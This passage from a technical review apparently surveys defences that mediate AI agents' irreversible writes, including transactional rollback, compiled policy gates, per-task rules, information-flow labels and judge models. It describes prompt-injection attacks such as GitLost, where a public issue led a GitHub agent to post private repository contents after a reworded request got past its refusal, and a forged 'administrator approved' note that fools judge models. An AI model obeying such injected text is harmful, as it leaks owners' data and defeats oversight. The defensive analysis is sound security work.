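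A sealed transaction can commit, making its effects final, once all earlier work on the same resources has finished, provided nothing the agent read has changed since. Atomix then applies the buffered writes and sends the email. If the transaction aborts, Atomix discards the buffered writes and the email, and undoes the reversible writes with compensating actions in reverse order. Until the transaction commits or aborts, the agent gets only a message that the email is queued, much as with GitHub's staged writes.

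To measure recovery, Mohammadi and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on 30 shop tasks from τ-bench and gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing. With Atomix, the agent finished 57% of tasks with no leftover or duplicate effects. With six other methods, including sagas, it did so on between 0% and 7% of tasks. When it restored a checkpoint and replayed the calls, it reached 53%, one task fewer than with Atomix.

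The email test separates those two methods more clearly. Each method ran 500 tasks that failed for one of five reasons, so no email should have gone out:

| Method | Emails sent by mistake |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation only | 400 |
| Restore a checkpoint and replay | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |

In 500 companion tasks that succeeded, every method sent the email as it should. Two older techniques also made no mistakes, though they needed two to three times as much code per tool. The last row shows how much Atomix depends on its adapters. If a developer labels an email as reversible, Atomix may send it before the task has succeeded.

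Atomix adds only 7.7 microseconds to each step, while a typical tool call takes between 50 milliseconds and 10 seconds. But the prototype runs in a single process, and it doesn't check whether a write makes sense. In one test, it committed all 22 invalid writes until the researchers added a separate check. Another component would still have to check that the release has passed its tests and been approved.

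### Judging the task as a whole

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, June 2026) delays more than Atomix does, so that it can inspect a whole task before any of it takes effect. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain an API key, summarizes them and prepares a message for the team's chat channel. Each step looks reasonable alone, and the leak is visible only in the path from the key to the message. A filter that looks for the key itself can miss it once the summary has changed its form.

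Cordon keeps four things for each task:

- a record of which results the agent derived from which earlier ones
- a shadow copy of the files, where the agent's changes stay until the end
- an outbox that holds every external action, with its destination and an idempotency key
- a recovery log for use after a crash

When the agent finishes, Cordon checks the whole record against its policy and, where necessary, asks a person. If the task passes, Cordon copies the file changes to the real workspace and releases the outbox; otherwise, it discards both. After a crash, it resends an action that may already have gone out only if it has evidence that the first attempt didn't complete.

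Atomix would create the shop's ticket immediately and close it if the task failed, so an engineer might see a ticket that soon disappears. Cordon would keep the ticket hidden in its outbox until the task had passed. But the agent couldn't act on the result of a release within the same task, and GitHub's staged runs have the same limit.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks that each led to a harmful write, such as a leaked secret or a mass deletion. An agent without protection carried out all 45. Stand-ins for existing defences, such as tool rules and output filters, stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed these tasks around the kinds of risk Cordon checks for, so the perfect score shows that it works on known patterns but doesn't predict how it would handle new ones. On ordinary benchmark tasks, Cordon made no clear difference to the success rate.

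Cordon can also undo changes to local files. In 15 trials of scripted failures, it did so in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could continue every time. Git's restore command left a median of 73 differences, mostly because Git doesn't track every file, and the task could never continue. A more thorough Git clean-up worked in 12 of the 15 trials.

Cordon's effect on speed depends on how people respond to approval requests. The 45 tasks took 25.6 seconds on average without Cordon. With it, they took 31.4 seconds (23% longer) when the reviewer approved everything and 23.6 seconds (7.5% less) when the reviewer rejected everything. Excluding time spent waiting for approval, tasks ran 25% to 28% faster with Cordon. Much of that saving came from stopping harmful tasks early, so a company whose agents mostly do harmless work shouldn't expect it.

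### Writes with no true undo

Neither system can take back a sent email. A refund returns the money, but the customer may already have paid an overdraft fee, so Li's ledger still counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a company sort actions by whether it can compensate for them and require explicit authorization for those it can't.

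Many of the tools that agents can use make changes that are hard to undo. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools from 20 MCP servers on a five-level scale of how hard their actions are to reverse. The lowest level covers reads. Of the 203 tools above it, they put 115 in the highest level, which covers actions that are hardest to reverse or that reveal something to outsiders. These ratings are drafts. When one of the researchers reviewed a sample with AI assistance, 75 of 148 ratings matched, and most of the others moved to a higher level.

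Research on undoing agents' actions is still scarce. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and found that 27, about 6%, expose a rollback mechanism. That count covers three abilities: correcting the agent's own memory, compensating a half-finished workflow and reversing an effect in the outside world, which is the rarest. The survey counts publications rather than products, so it is a better measure of researchers' attention than of what companies have installed.

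Holding irreversible writes until the end also doesn't fully protect a task with two of them. Suppose the agent has to charge a customer and then email a receipt. Atomix releases such writes one after the other, and if the second keeps failing, it can only stop and record that the first has already happened. No software on top of the two services can ensure that both writes succeed or both fail unless the services support it. The order still matters, because if the charge goes first and the email fails, the shop can send the receipt later, whereas the reverse order could send a receipt for a payment that never happened.

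## Who writes the rules, and which rules can be enforced?

A mediation layer is only as good as its rules, as the faulty baggage gate and the mislabelled email tool showed. Rules for an agent's writes come from three sources, and each tends to fail in its own way:

| Source | Starting point | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer writes them | The policy and knowledge of the systems | Nobody writes a needed rule, or somebody writes it wrongly |
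| Software translates a written policy | The policy document | A sentence changes its meaning on the way |
| A model writes them for each task | The user's request | The request is too vague to settle what the agent may do |

### From a sentence to a rule

Reddy and colleagues wrote their airline gates by hand. An engineer who does this can think about each rule, but has to repeat the work whenever the policy or a tool changes. One compromise is to have a model draft the rules and people correct them. *LEANGUARD* (2026) did this for the airline, shop and telecoms policies in τ²-bench, producing 45 rules for 43 tools in 583 lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. One person can review that much, but the airline policy is only 167 lines long, and many companies have far longer manuals.

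Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) automated more of the work in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*. Their software turns policy documents into guard code for each tool. According to Yu and colleagues, it revises each guard until the guard passes tests built from examples that a model wrote. If the model misreads the policy, the same mistake can therefore appear in both the guard and its tests.

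Yu and colleagues also traced what happens to individual sentences. The shop's policy tells the agent to "authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation". The model translated that into a rule like this:

```text
block   every tool
until   the user is authenticated
```

The rule looks right, but the agent authenticates customers by calling `find_user_id_by_email` or `find_user_id_by_name_zip`, and the rule blocks both. No conversation could ever get past it. The researchers' compiler uses a table of the tools that can make each condition true, and exempts those tools:

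```text
block   every tool except find_user_id_by_email
        and find_user_id_by_name_zip
until   the user is authenticated
```

The enforced rule leaves out the words "at the beginning" because a gate checks tool calls, not what the agent talks about first. This omission does little harm here, since an agent that can't look anything up has little to reveal.

Another policy sentence lost much more of its meaning when it was compiled. A telecoms policy told the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the company should send one. The rule named real tools and conditions, so it passed the compiler's structural checks. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying recorded conversations in which an agent without a gate had succeeded. The rule would have blocked 47 of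 the 49 payment requests in those conversations.

Of 79 candidate rules that the model extracted from the airline policy, 29 had a structural defect, as did 7 of 53 for the shop. After repairs, a majority vote over five attempts and the removal of duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules remained. A frontier model made similar mistakes. One of its airline rules would have refused every call because it required authentication, and the airline has no authentication tool. Zhang, Kweon and Han got a better result from a single attempt. A model compiled 16 airline rules, which gave the right answer in 32 of 33 hand-written tests.

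The form of a rule also affects whether a write is blocked when a fact is missing. A rule that blocks a write *until* the customer has confirmed it keeps blocking if the record of the confirmation is lost, but a rule that blocks a write *while* an account is frozen lets the write through if the layer can't find the account's status. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer "until" rules for confirmations and authorizations.

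*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) gives two criteria for a translation. Coverage means that every relevant requirement has a rule, and faithfulness means that every rule is justified by the requirement behind it. To test faithfulness, the system translates each rule back into ordinary language without access to the original sentence. This test would probably catch the inverted rule about overdue bills.

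In *interwhen* (2026), a model turns a rule about refunds into a function that runs before `cancel_order`. It also writes a formal specification and a Lean proof that the function matches it. The proof rules out bugs in the function, but the model may have misread the company's policy when it wrote the specification.

According to Yu and colleagues, *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) presents a method in which a person guides a model as it translates the policy into logical constraints. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once, then checks each call against those constraints.

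### Rules for a single task

AgentSpec, a 2025 system by Wang, Poskitt and Sun that later work often refers to, introduced a small language for rules that a program enforces while the agent works. A model can also write these rules. For rules generated for agents that control a physical or simulated body, Yu and colleagues quote a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, so the rules were mostly right but missed nearly three in ten of the cases they should have covered.

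In the other system, Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, had a model write new rules for every task. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. The initial rules allow only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack chat. The model proposes rules that allow this. An SMT solver finds that they permit more than before, so they need approval.
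3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model proposes to allow posts only to that name. This only removes permissions, so it takes effect at once.
4. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this misleads the model into proposing a rule that allows it, the solver again finds an expansion, and the approver can refuse.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark with malicious instructions hidden in emails, web pages and similar material. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of the rule updates needed approval. On a second benchmark, ASB, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%.

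Yu and colleagues reran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a 26-billion-parameter model. With Progent, 5.6% of attacks succeeded, compared with 46.5% without a defence and none with their own compiled rules. Nine of Progent's 16 failures came from a single request, "pay the bill, like last month". The request doesn't name the recipient's account, so rules derived from it can't restrict the account. A rule from the written policy lets the agent pay only people the user has named or paid before, however the user words the request. But in another task, this rule blocked a legitimate payment because the account number appeared only in the bill.

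### ActGov: fixed questions for the model

Rules for a single task fit that task closely, while company-wide rules hold even when a request is vague. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, combine both. A write goes through only if it satisfies three layers of rules:

- Task permissions list the tools and resources that the user's request needs.
- Hard invariants apply to every task. One example is a ban on outgoing network actions that stem from injected text.
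- Procedural obligations require a further step first, for instance when it is unclear where a recipient's address came from.

Some of these rules depend on what a text means. For these, ActGov has a model fill in a multiple-choice form, with questions such as whether an argument came from the user or from an untrusted email. Code then adds the facts it can compute from the call and the history, and makes the decision. An attacker therefore can't get a payment approved by persuading the model to approve it, but can still try to make the model label a false account number as the user's own. The code would then base its decision on that false label, even if the rule itself was correct.

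GPT-5.5 drafted ActGov's rules over ten rounds from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and examples of attacks, and people reviewed the rules. Z3, an SMT solver, searched each version for a combination of answers that the rules would allow but that broke a stated security condition. The search covers every possible combination of answers, but it checks only the stated conditions.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues built rules from half the attack cases in AgentDojo and AgentDyn and tested them on the other half. In AgentDyn, agents often have to follow legitimate instructions that they find in outside text. These are the results for DeepSeek-v4-pro, one of four models they tested. Tasks completed are for runs without an attack:

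| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| ActGov with the other benchmark's rules | 22.4% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% |

On AgentDyn, the rates correspond to about 24 successful attacks in 280 attempts without a defence and two with ActGov. The last row shows the risk for companies that want to reuse rules, because ActGov stayed safe on unfamiliar tasks by refusing most of the work. The quality of the rule writer also affected usefulness rather than safety. Without human review, and with fewer rounds and less data, three models wrote AgentDyn rules that kept successful attacks below 1%, but the agent completed only 28% to 53% of its tasks, depending on which model wrote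 the rules.

### Trident: templates chosen before the email is opened

Progent's rule-writing model reads tool results, so an attacker's text can influence the rules it proposes. *Trident* (November 2026) divides the work among three models to prevent this. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to handle a caterer's email forwarded by Jane, the user's manager, and to pay the invoice from the team account. An attacker has added a line saying the caterer's bank details have changed.

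1. Before any model reads the email, the policy model sees the user's request, the administrator's general rules and the tool descriptions. It selects a template from the administrator's library that permits one payment of at most $5,000 to an account in the company's vendor records.
2. The data model reads the email but has no permissions. It answers questions with a fixed set of answers, such as which of three known vendors sent the invoice.
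3. The planning model never sees the email's text. It looks up the vendor, and ordinary code copies the account number from the company's records into the template.
4. The planning model proposes the payment. If the payment succeeds, it uses up the rule.

The attacker's account fails the check because it comes from the email, not the vendor records. A second payment to the same caterer, such as one for a broken plate, needs the user's approval for that exact call. The amount is less secure because no company record contains it, so an attacker who alters the invoice can ask for any amount up to the cap.

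Trident also limits how much the email can steer the plan. Each answer that reaches the planning model counts against a budget measured in bits. A yes-or-no answer uses 1 bit, and a choice among three vendors uses log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. With a total budget of *b* bits for answers and error signals, an attacker can choose among at most 2ᵇ courses of action, which is 1,024 for 10 bits. The budget does not limit how harmful those actions are, so a single bit could still trigger a bad write that the rules permit.

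The researchers built a benchmark of 45 tasks, 43 of which leave part of the plan to the untrusted text. They ran 360 attacks on each model and repeated the whole test three times:

| Model | Attacks succeeded, no defence | Attacks succeeded, Trident | Tasks completed under attack, Progent | Tasks completed under attack, Trident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 68.1% | 4.1% | 35.4% | 54.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.9% | 3.4% | 55.7% | 64.4% |
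| gpt-oss-120b | 62.5% | 4.8% | 33.9% | 55.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.0% | 3.9% | 68.7% | 74.2% |

The attack rates for Trident assume a user who approves every request. If the user rejects every request that shows the attacker's call, no attack succeeds. With Progent, between 5.8% and 11.9% of attacks succeed even with such a user. The researchers chose older models because newer ones resist the attacks in these benchmarks, which would have made the defence's effect hard to measure.

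Trident works best when the user's request determines most of the plan. On the 18 tasks where the email decides which actions to take, it completed only 22% to 41% of attacked runs. In these tasks, an injected action looks like any other action the email asks for, and the user has to spot it. Writing the administrator's general rules carefully made little difference to completion rates. GPT-4.1 completed 54.2% of attacked runs with careful rules and 52.5% with generic rules. The general rules still limit what a careless approval can let through, because even an approved call must satisfy them.

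### When each write is allowed but the series is not

Trident's single-use payment rule depends on what the agent has already done, and so do the transfer limits that Dogwood can enforce. Suppose the online shop lets its agent refund up to $50 without approval. A customer who keeps complaining, or an attacker who has injected instructions, could collect $45 again and again. A running total stops this:

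```python
def refund_gate(customer, amount, today):
    if not 0 < amount <= 50:
        return "reject: outside the single-refund limit"
    if refunded[customer, today] + amount > 500:
        return "reject: daily limit reached"
    refunded[customer, today] += amount
    return "allow"
```

Eleven refunds of $45 come to $495. The twelfth would bring the total to $540, so the gate blocks it. The date has to come from a clock the agent can't influence, and the check and the update have to be one protected step, as with the transfers that shared a budget. A limit per customer would still let somebody with 20 customer accounts collect $9,900 in a day, so the shop needs a second total for all refunds together.

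Other series of actions have a combined effect that no counter measures. Taneja and Weber's gate detects a command that downloads a script and immediately runs it. It caught none of three variants that used separate commands to download the script, make it executable and run it, because no single command both downloaded and ran the script.

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, handle one important class of such series by attaching labels to data. In their example, the agent may upload a status report to an outside site but must not send out the company's server inventory:

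```text
upload  report.txt                     allowed
copy    servers.csv over report.txt    allowed
upload  report.txt                     refused
```

The two uploads are identical commands. Tether refuses the later one because copying passed the inventory's "sensitive" label to the report. It would still refuse the upload if the agent made ten copies in between. To find out what a command does, Tether runs it in a disposable copy of the file system and holds its network requests. It keeps the changes and releases the requests only if the rules allow everything it observed. Tether tracks labels but does not yet count actions, so it couldn't enforce the refund limit.

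Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. They compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a second model judges each command:

| Monitor | Harmful runs stopped (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's rules | 89.2% | 3.5% |

Auto Mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts, which harness permissions also miss. Most of Tether's false alarms were reasonable, such as those about 50 edits to protected files that the task had not called for. But the comparison favours Tether, because it covers only runs whose actions Tether can track and because the researchers had refined its 24 rules using recordings from the same benchmarks. They judge that no formal monitor can handle 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other, because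 doing so requires understanding the content. One example is malicious code in a file that the agent is allowed to edit.

### What a monitor can guarantee

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) starts from a result in Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which is that a monitor that can only watch a program and stop it can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule that is broken at a definite moment and can't be repaired afterward. "Never release a version without approval" is a safety property, but "every outage ticket eventually gets an answer" is not, because the answer could still come however long the ticket has waited. Adding a deadline would make a violation visible, but a gate that can only refuse writes still couldn't make anyone answer the ticket.

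Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) studied a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can hold back an action and insert it later. For example, it can enforce the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation, by holding the payment until the agent issues the confirmation and then letting both through. A gate must allow or refuse the payment immediately, so it either risks a payment that is never confirmed or blocks agents that would have confirmed.

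Ray proves that a gate in front of irreversible writes is strictly weaker than an edit automaton. Such a gate can enforce a rule, without interfering with an agent that obeys it, only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can tell from the history whether the next write would break it. Staging makes some other rules enforceable, because GitHub's write job and Cordon's outbox can hold a write until the agent has finished.

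*Soteria* (2026) gets around the limit differently, by having the agent write a plan first. A verifier then checks that every possible run of the plan obeys the policy and that the plan can't get stuck halfway. If the tools behave as described, this can establish facts about the future that no monitor of past actions could.

The refund gate has to remember a total for every customer, and the number of customers has no limit. The rule is still easy to enforce, but checking a set of such rules for mistakes can be impossible. Ray considers the basic question of whether a set of rules can ever refuse anything. No program can answer this correctly in every case if the rules use two counters that can go up or down and be tested for zero. If the counters only go up, each rule compares one counter with a fixed limit, and customers' totals stay separate, a program can always answer it. The shop should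 therefore start a new total each day instead of subtracting from an old one.

### Rules that need judgement

All of this assumes that the gate has the relevant facts. *PROBE* (2026) lists 20 policies for a flight-booking assistant, and ordinary code can check 16 of them from the data. For the other four, it used a model as a judge during training. Two of these concern suggestions the assistant should make, one forbids revealing internal pricing, and one requires the customer's explicit confirmation before a change.

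A company can sometimes replace a judgement with a record that software can check. If the customer has to approve a change by pressing a button that shows exactly what will change, the gate can check for that approval instead of interpreting a reply such as "sure, sounds good". Whether a ticket reveals something confidential can't be checked this way, and having a model read the text may be the only practical alternative to human review.

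A model judge must be given the company's own policy as well as a general standard of what is dangerous. Taneja and Weber found 705 published skills, which are instruction files for agents, that three scanners and a model judge had all rated clean. Each included an instruction to do something that common security standards prohibit, typically to download a script and run it without inspecting it. The ratings were reasonable because the scripts were not malicious, but a company may still forbid its agents to run scripts this way.

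Even a good judge makes errors, and an attacker can try repeatedly. If it misses a share *β* of harmful writes, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *H* attempts gets through is:

```text
1 − (1 − β)^H
```

If a judge misses 5% of malicious instructions, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts gets through is 64%. Lowering the threshold for blocking reduces the misses but blocks more legitimate work. Ray had 23 models judge 97 genuine and 35 malicious instructions from AgentDojo. When Ray set thresholds to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%, every judge had to block everything. This was due more to the small sample than to the judges, since half of the 35 malicious examples is too few to support such a guarantee. With a target of 10%, Gemma-2-9B, the judge Ray examined most closely, still blocked 78% of the genuine instructions. The judges saw short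 instructions without context, so a current frontier model with the full conversation should do better.

An attacker can also write text meant to mislead the judge. When Ray added a short note claiming that an administrator had already approved the action, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. *PolicyGuide* (2026) warns that its system, whose verifier is itself a model, should not be the only control for high-stakes actions.

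Blocking a write also changes what the agent does next. Ray ran a small agent through 949 attacked tasks with and without a judge that could block its tool calls. The strictest judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it stopped 78% of calls, and the agent's success rate fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison of 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without that judge and 5 succeeded only with it. In those 5, a refusal had led the agent to act differently, and an attack then worked. Tests on recorded runs, including Tether's, can't detect this because the recording continues as if the call had not been blocked. A company should therefore also test its rules on a running agent that can react to each refusal.

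## What harm can still come from a write the rules allow?

Suppose the operations agent files a ticket in the payments team's queue while the incident is still open and nobody else has reported it. The write passes every check on the operation, the destination and the record's state. The ticket may still contain an error rate that the agent made up, a customer's home address, or a sentence from an outside comment that another agent will follow as an instruction.

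A wrapper can't test whether the agent's prose is true, as the tip to the Philadelphia police showed, but it can reduce the number of facts the agent has to state. For the ticket, it could copy the error rate from the monitoring system and let the agent write only a short description. It can also label the text with its source. GitHub's Safe Outputs adds metadata to each new item, either in a footer or in the API record, to identify the workflow and run that created it. An engineer who knows that an agent wrote the description may check it before waking a colleague.

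### GitLost: a private file in a public comment

On 6 July 2026 Noma Security, which sells security products for AI agents, disclosed a way to make GitHub Agentic Workflows publish private data. It named the problem GitLost. According to Levi, in *GitLost*, the workflow had four relevant settings:

- It started whenever somebody, or some other automation, assigned an issue.
- The agent read the issue's title and body.
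- The agent could post a comment in reply.
- The agent could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

Noma's researchers opened an issue in a public repository. It looked like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting, but it contained instructions for the agent. An automation assigned the issue, which started the workflow. The agent then fetched the READMEs from that repository and a private one, and posted their contents in a public comment.

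Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the researchers used their own repositories, so the test proves that such a leak is possible but not that any organisation lost data this way. The model refused the request at first, but complied after the researchers reworded it. The workflow's permissions allowed the leak whichever way the model responded.

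The comment broke no rule about writes. It was a single comment on the issue that had started the run, made through an operation the developer had allowed. Less than a month earlier, GitHub had listed the product's safeguards as content filtering, read-only permissions, a sandbox, a firewall and validated outputs. Read-only permissions didn't prevent the leak, because the agent only needed to read a file and request one permitted comment. The firewall didn't prevent it either, because the data left through GitHub itself.

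A filter for secrets would probably have missed it too. GitHub (2025) added a scanner to its MCP server that looks for credentials in tool calls involving public repositories. But a README usually contains ordinary prose, which can be confidential without matching any pattern for a password or token.

Invariant Labs, a security company, had already used the same combination in May 2025, when it extracted private data through GitHub's MCP server using a public issue, according to *GitHub MCP exploited* (pratikdhanave, 2025). The attack worked against Claude 4 Opus, then a new model.

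### Which control would have broken the chain

The leak needed three things at once, and a company can remove any of them:

| What the leak needed | In Noma's workflow | What would have removed it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text that reaches the agent | A public issue | A filter that shows the agent only text from trusted authors |
| Access to private data | Read access across the organisation | A limit to the current repository |
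| A public place to write | A comment on the same issue | A ban on public writes by agents with private access, or a person's approval |

The limit on reading is the best choice here. A workflow that answers public issues seldom needs access to the organisation's private repositories, and enforcing the limit doesn't require judging what a text means. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*, Noma's advice includes minimal permissions and restrictions on what agents can post publicly. Noma also suggests cleaning users' text before the agent reads it, but this is weaker because an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways.

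Noma calls GitLost a critical vulnerability, while Expert Insights attributes it to a workflow with too many permissions and a guardrail that an attacker could bypass with the right wording. Both descriptions are partly right. By default, GitHub lets an agent read only the current repository and public ones, so somebody had to give this workflow an extra credential. But `allowed-repos`, the setting that limits which repositories the agent may read, defaults to `all`. If a developer adds a broad token for one purpose, the agent can therefore read every repository the token can reach unless the developer also restricts that setting.

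GitHub once provided that second limit automatically. Its earlier documentation described a lockdown mode that stopped workflows in public repositories from using a token's access to private ones. On 17 March 2026, GitHub replaced the automatic lockdown with integrity filtering, according to its *Weekly Update* (2026) of 18 March. The new filter restricts whose text the agent reads, which is a control on the first row of the table, not the second. By default, it left the agent free to read any repository its token covered.

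The filter gives each issue, comment or code change a level of trust:

| Level | Typical content |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Code that is already in the main branch |
| `approved` | Text from the repository's owners, members and collaborators |
| `unapproved` | Text from outside contributors |
| `none` | Text from people with no history in the project |

In public repositories, the agent by default sees only text at the `approved` level or above. GitHub filters the rest out of tool-call results and logs each removal. This filter should have hidden a stranger's issue from the agent, and it is unclear why it didn't in Noma's test. The workflow may have used a lower level or an older version of the software, or passed the issue's text to the model by a route the filter doesn't cover. Since Noma owned the repositories, the test issue may also have come from an account whose text the filter lets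 through.

The filter blocks text that some workflows need. An agent that sorts bug reports from the public has to read strangers' text, so its developer must lower the filter's level and rely on the other two rows. Aident AI's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* suggests splitting such a job between one agent that handles public text and another that has private access, so that neither has both.

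### Tracking where data came from

The third row of the table needs a rule about the origin of data, since a comment is harmless or harmful depending on what the agent read first. Tether does this for files by passing labels from one file to the next. GitHub's gateway builds on an older model called decentralized information flow control, in which every resource and every agent carries labels. Secrecy labels record which private sources the data came from, and integrity labels record how far to trust it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from the company's research group, gives two rules, which come to this:

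```text
read   if  secrecy(resource)   ⊆ secrecy(agent)
       and integrity(resource) ⊇ minimum integrity(agent)

write  if  secrecy(agent)      ⊆ secrecy(resource)
       and integrity(resource) ⊆ integrity(agent)
```

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in", and ⊇ means "contains". In GitLost, the agent could read the private repository `testlocal` only if the agent's secrecy label included that repository. A public comment has an empty secrecy label, which cannot contain the agent's label, so the write rule blocks the comment regardless of how the attacker worded the issue or how the model interpreted it.

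This protection blocks legitimate work as well, because the label belongs to the agent and not to a particular sentence. Suppose the shop's operations agent may read the private repository `shop/checkout`:

| Write | Destination's label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket in `shop/checkout` | `{shop/checkout}` | Allowed |
| Ticket in `shop/payments`, also private | `{shop/payments}` | Refused |
| Public notice that payments work again | `{}` | Refused |

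Refusing the ticket in `shop/payments` would stop the agent from doing its most ordinary job. An administrator can prevent this by adding an exception that lets the payments queue accept data from the checkout repository, provided everyone who can read the queue is also allowed to see that data. For the public notice, a person could approve the exact text, or a wrapper could publish one of a few fixed messages, which leaves little room for private data.

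GitHub ran into this problem in its own work. It recorded in an issue that an agent auditing a public repository could not read the logs there because the gateway labelled all such logs secret. GitHub says a release on 24 March made the label depend on whether the repository was private. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs elsewhere.

Coarser labels cause fewer refusals but let more leaks through. GitHub says its gateway at first marked all private data with the single tag `secret`, and a later version used a separate tag for each repository. With one shared tag, an agent that had read the payroll repository could write to any other private repository without breaking the rule.

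Labels also protect nothing until a system enforces them. GitHub Next wrote that Agentic Workflows tracked secrecy but did not yet act on it, so it could not prevent leaks between repositories. The gateway had a setting for which labels a write tool accepts. But GitHub documented that when a workflow could read `all` repositories, which was the default, the software set this to a wildcard that accepted every write.

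### GitHub's response

In the days after the disclosure, GitHub had not replied to The Register's questions or added the documentation warning that Noma had proposed, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. The Next Web also wrote that the flaw has no fix in code. That fairly describes the model, which nobody can patch to ignore every hostile instruction, but software can block the leak without changing the model.

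GitHub released such software a week after the disclosure. Version 0.82.9 of Agentic Workflows, dated 13 July, corrected a default so that workflows in public repositories can't read private ones through the command-line route, according to GitHub's *Releases*. Developers who want private data to reach public places now have to ask for it. GitHub's *feat* (2026), a code change merged the day before, added the setting, and its text doesn't mention GitLost:

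| Setting | Effect | In strict mode |
|---|---|---|
| No setting | Both protections apply | Permitted |
| `private-to-public-flows: allow` | Turns off the limit on reading and the check on public writes | Refused |
| A list of tool servers | Exempts those servers from the check on public writes | Permitted |

The last row means strict mode doesn't guarantee that the write check covers every server. A team that relies on strict mode should search its workflows for such lists.

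Some writes create a new public place instead of posting to an existing one. Until June 2026, an agent that created a repository through GitHub's MCP server without stating its visibility got a public one. SamMorrowDrums (2026) points out in *fix(repos): default create_repository to private when visibility omitted* that this could expose source code and its whole history. The fix makes such repositories private. A company that allows an operation should therefore check what happens when the agent omits each optional argument.

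### Writes that start something else

A write can do more than change a record, because other software may act on that change. In Noma's test, an automation assigned an issue, and the assignment started the agent. Nobody with authority had read the issue's text by then, although the assignment made it look as if someone had.

Suppose the shop's operations agent can only create tickets, and the payments team has a coding agent that picks up new tickets and can deploy. A customer's comment on an incident report asks for an old version with a known security hole. The operations agent can't deploy anything, so it files a polite ticket:

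```text
Title:  Restore checkout 4.16.0
Body:   Customers report that the previous version worked.
```

An allowed write can still pass an outsider's suggestion to an agent with wider rights. If one agent puts the suggestion in a ticket that is in the right queue and contains no secret, the write is allowed. The coding agent, which has wider rights, then reads the ticket as a request from a colleague's account and carries it out. Each mediation layer checked its own agent's write correctly, but the ticket didn't show that the suggestion came from an outsider.

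GitHub's integrity filter is vulnerable to the same problem. It counts text from certain trusted bots and everything in a private repository as `approved`. If a trusted bot repeats a stranger's words in a comment, those words could reach the next agent as trusted text. A public support form that creates tickets in a private repository would have the same effect. Developers can also choose a label that raises an issue to `approved`, and an agent with permission to add that label could promote a stranger's issue by itself.

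The integrity half of the write rule addresses this. An agent that has read untrusted text may write only to places trusted no more than that text, so its ticket should not count as `approved`. GitHub already applies this idea to the memory that agents keep between runs, storing it separately for each trust level. For tickets, the shop's layer could use its own log to add an `origin: outside` field that the agent cannot change. The coding agent's layer could then require a person to approve any deployment that such a ticket prompts.

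Ordinary automation can be just as dangerous as a second agent. On 1 September 2026, somebody posted at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments to 61 public repositories, most of them within 43 minutes. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) reports that each post hid a command aimed at the automation the post would trigger. The attack works only where a workflow pastes the post's text directly into a command-line script. Radware, the security company that found the posts, saw evidence that the commands ran in two cases but could not tell whether they changed any code.

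StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* describes another campaign that involved no agents. Attackers used compromised accounts to push a script to repositories' main branches, GitHub Actions ran the script, which stole secrets, and the attackers then quickly reversed their changes. *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the script ran in more than 1,800 repositories and collected cloud credentials. An agent that can change a file which automation runs therefore has, in effect, the automation's rights as well as its own. The shop should list what each permitted write can start and judge the write by the most powerful item on that list.

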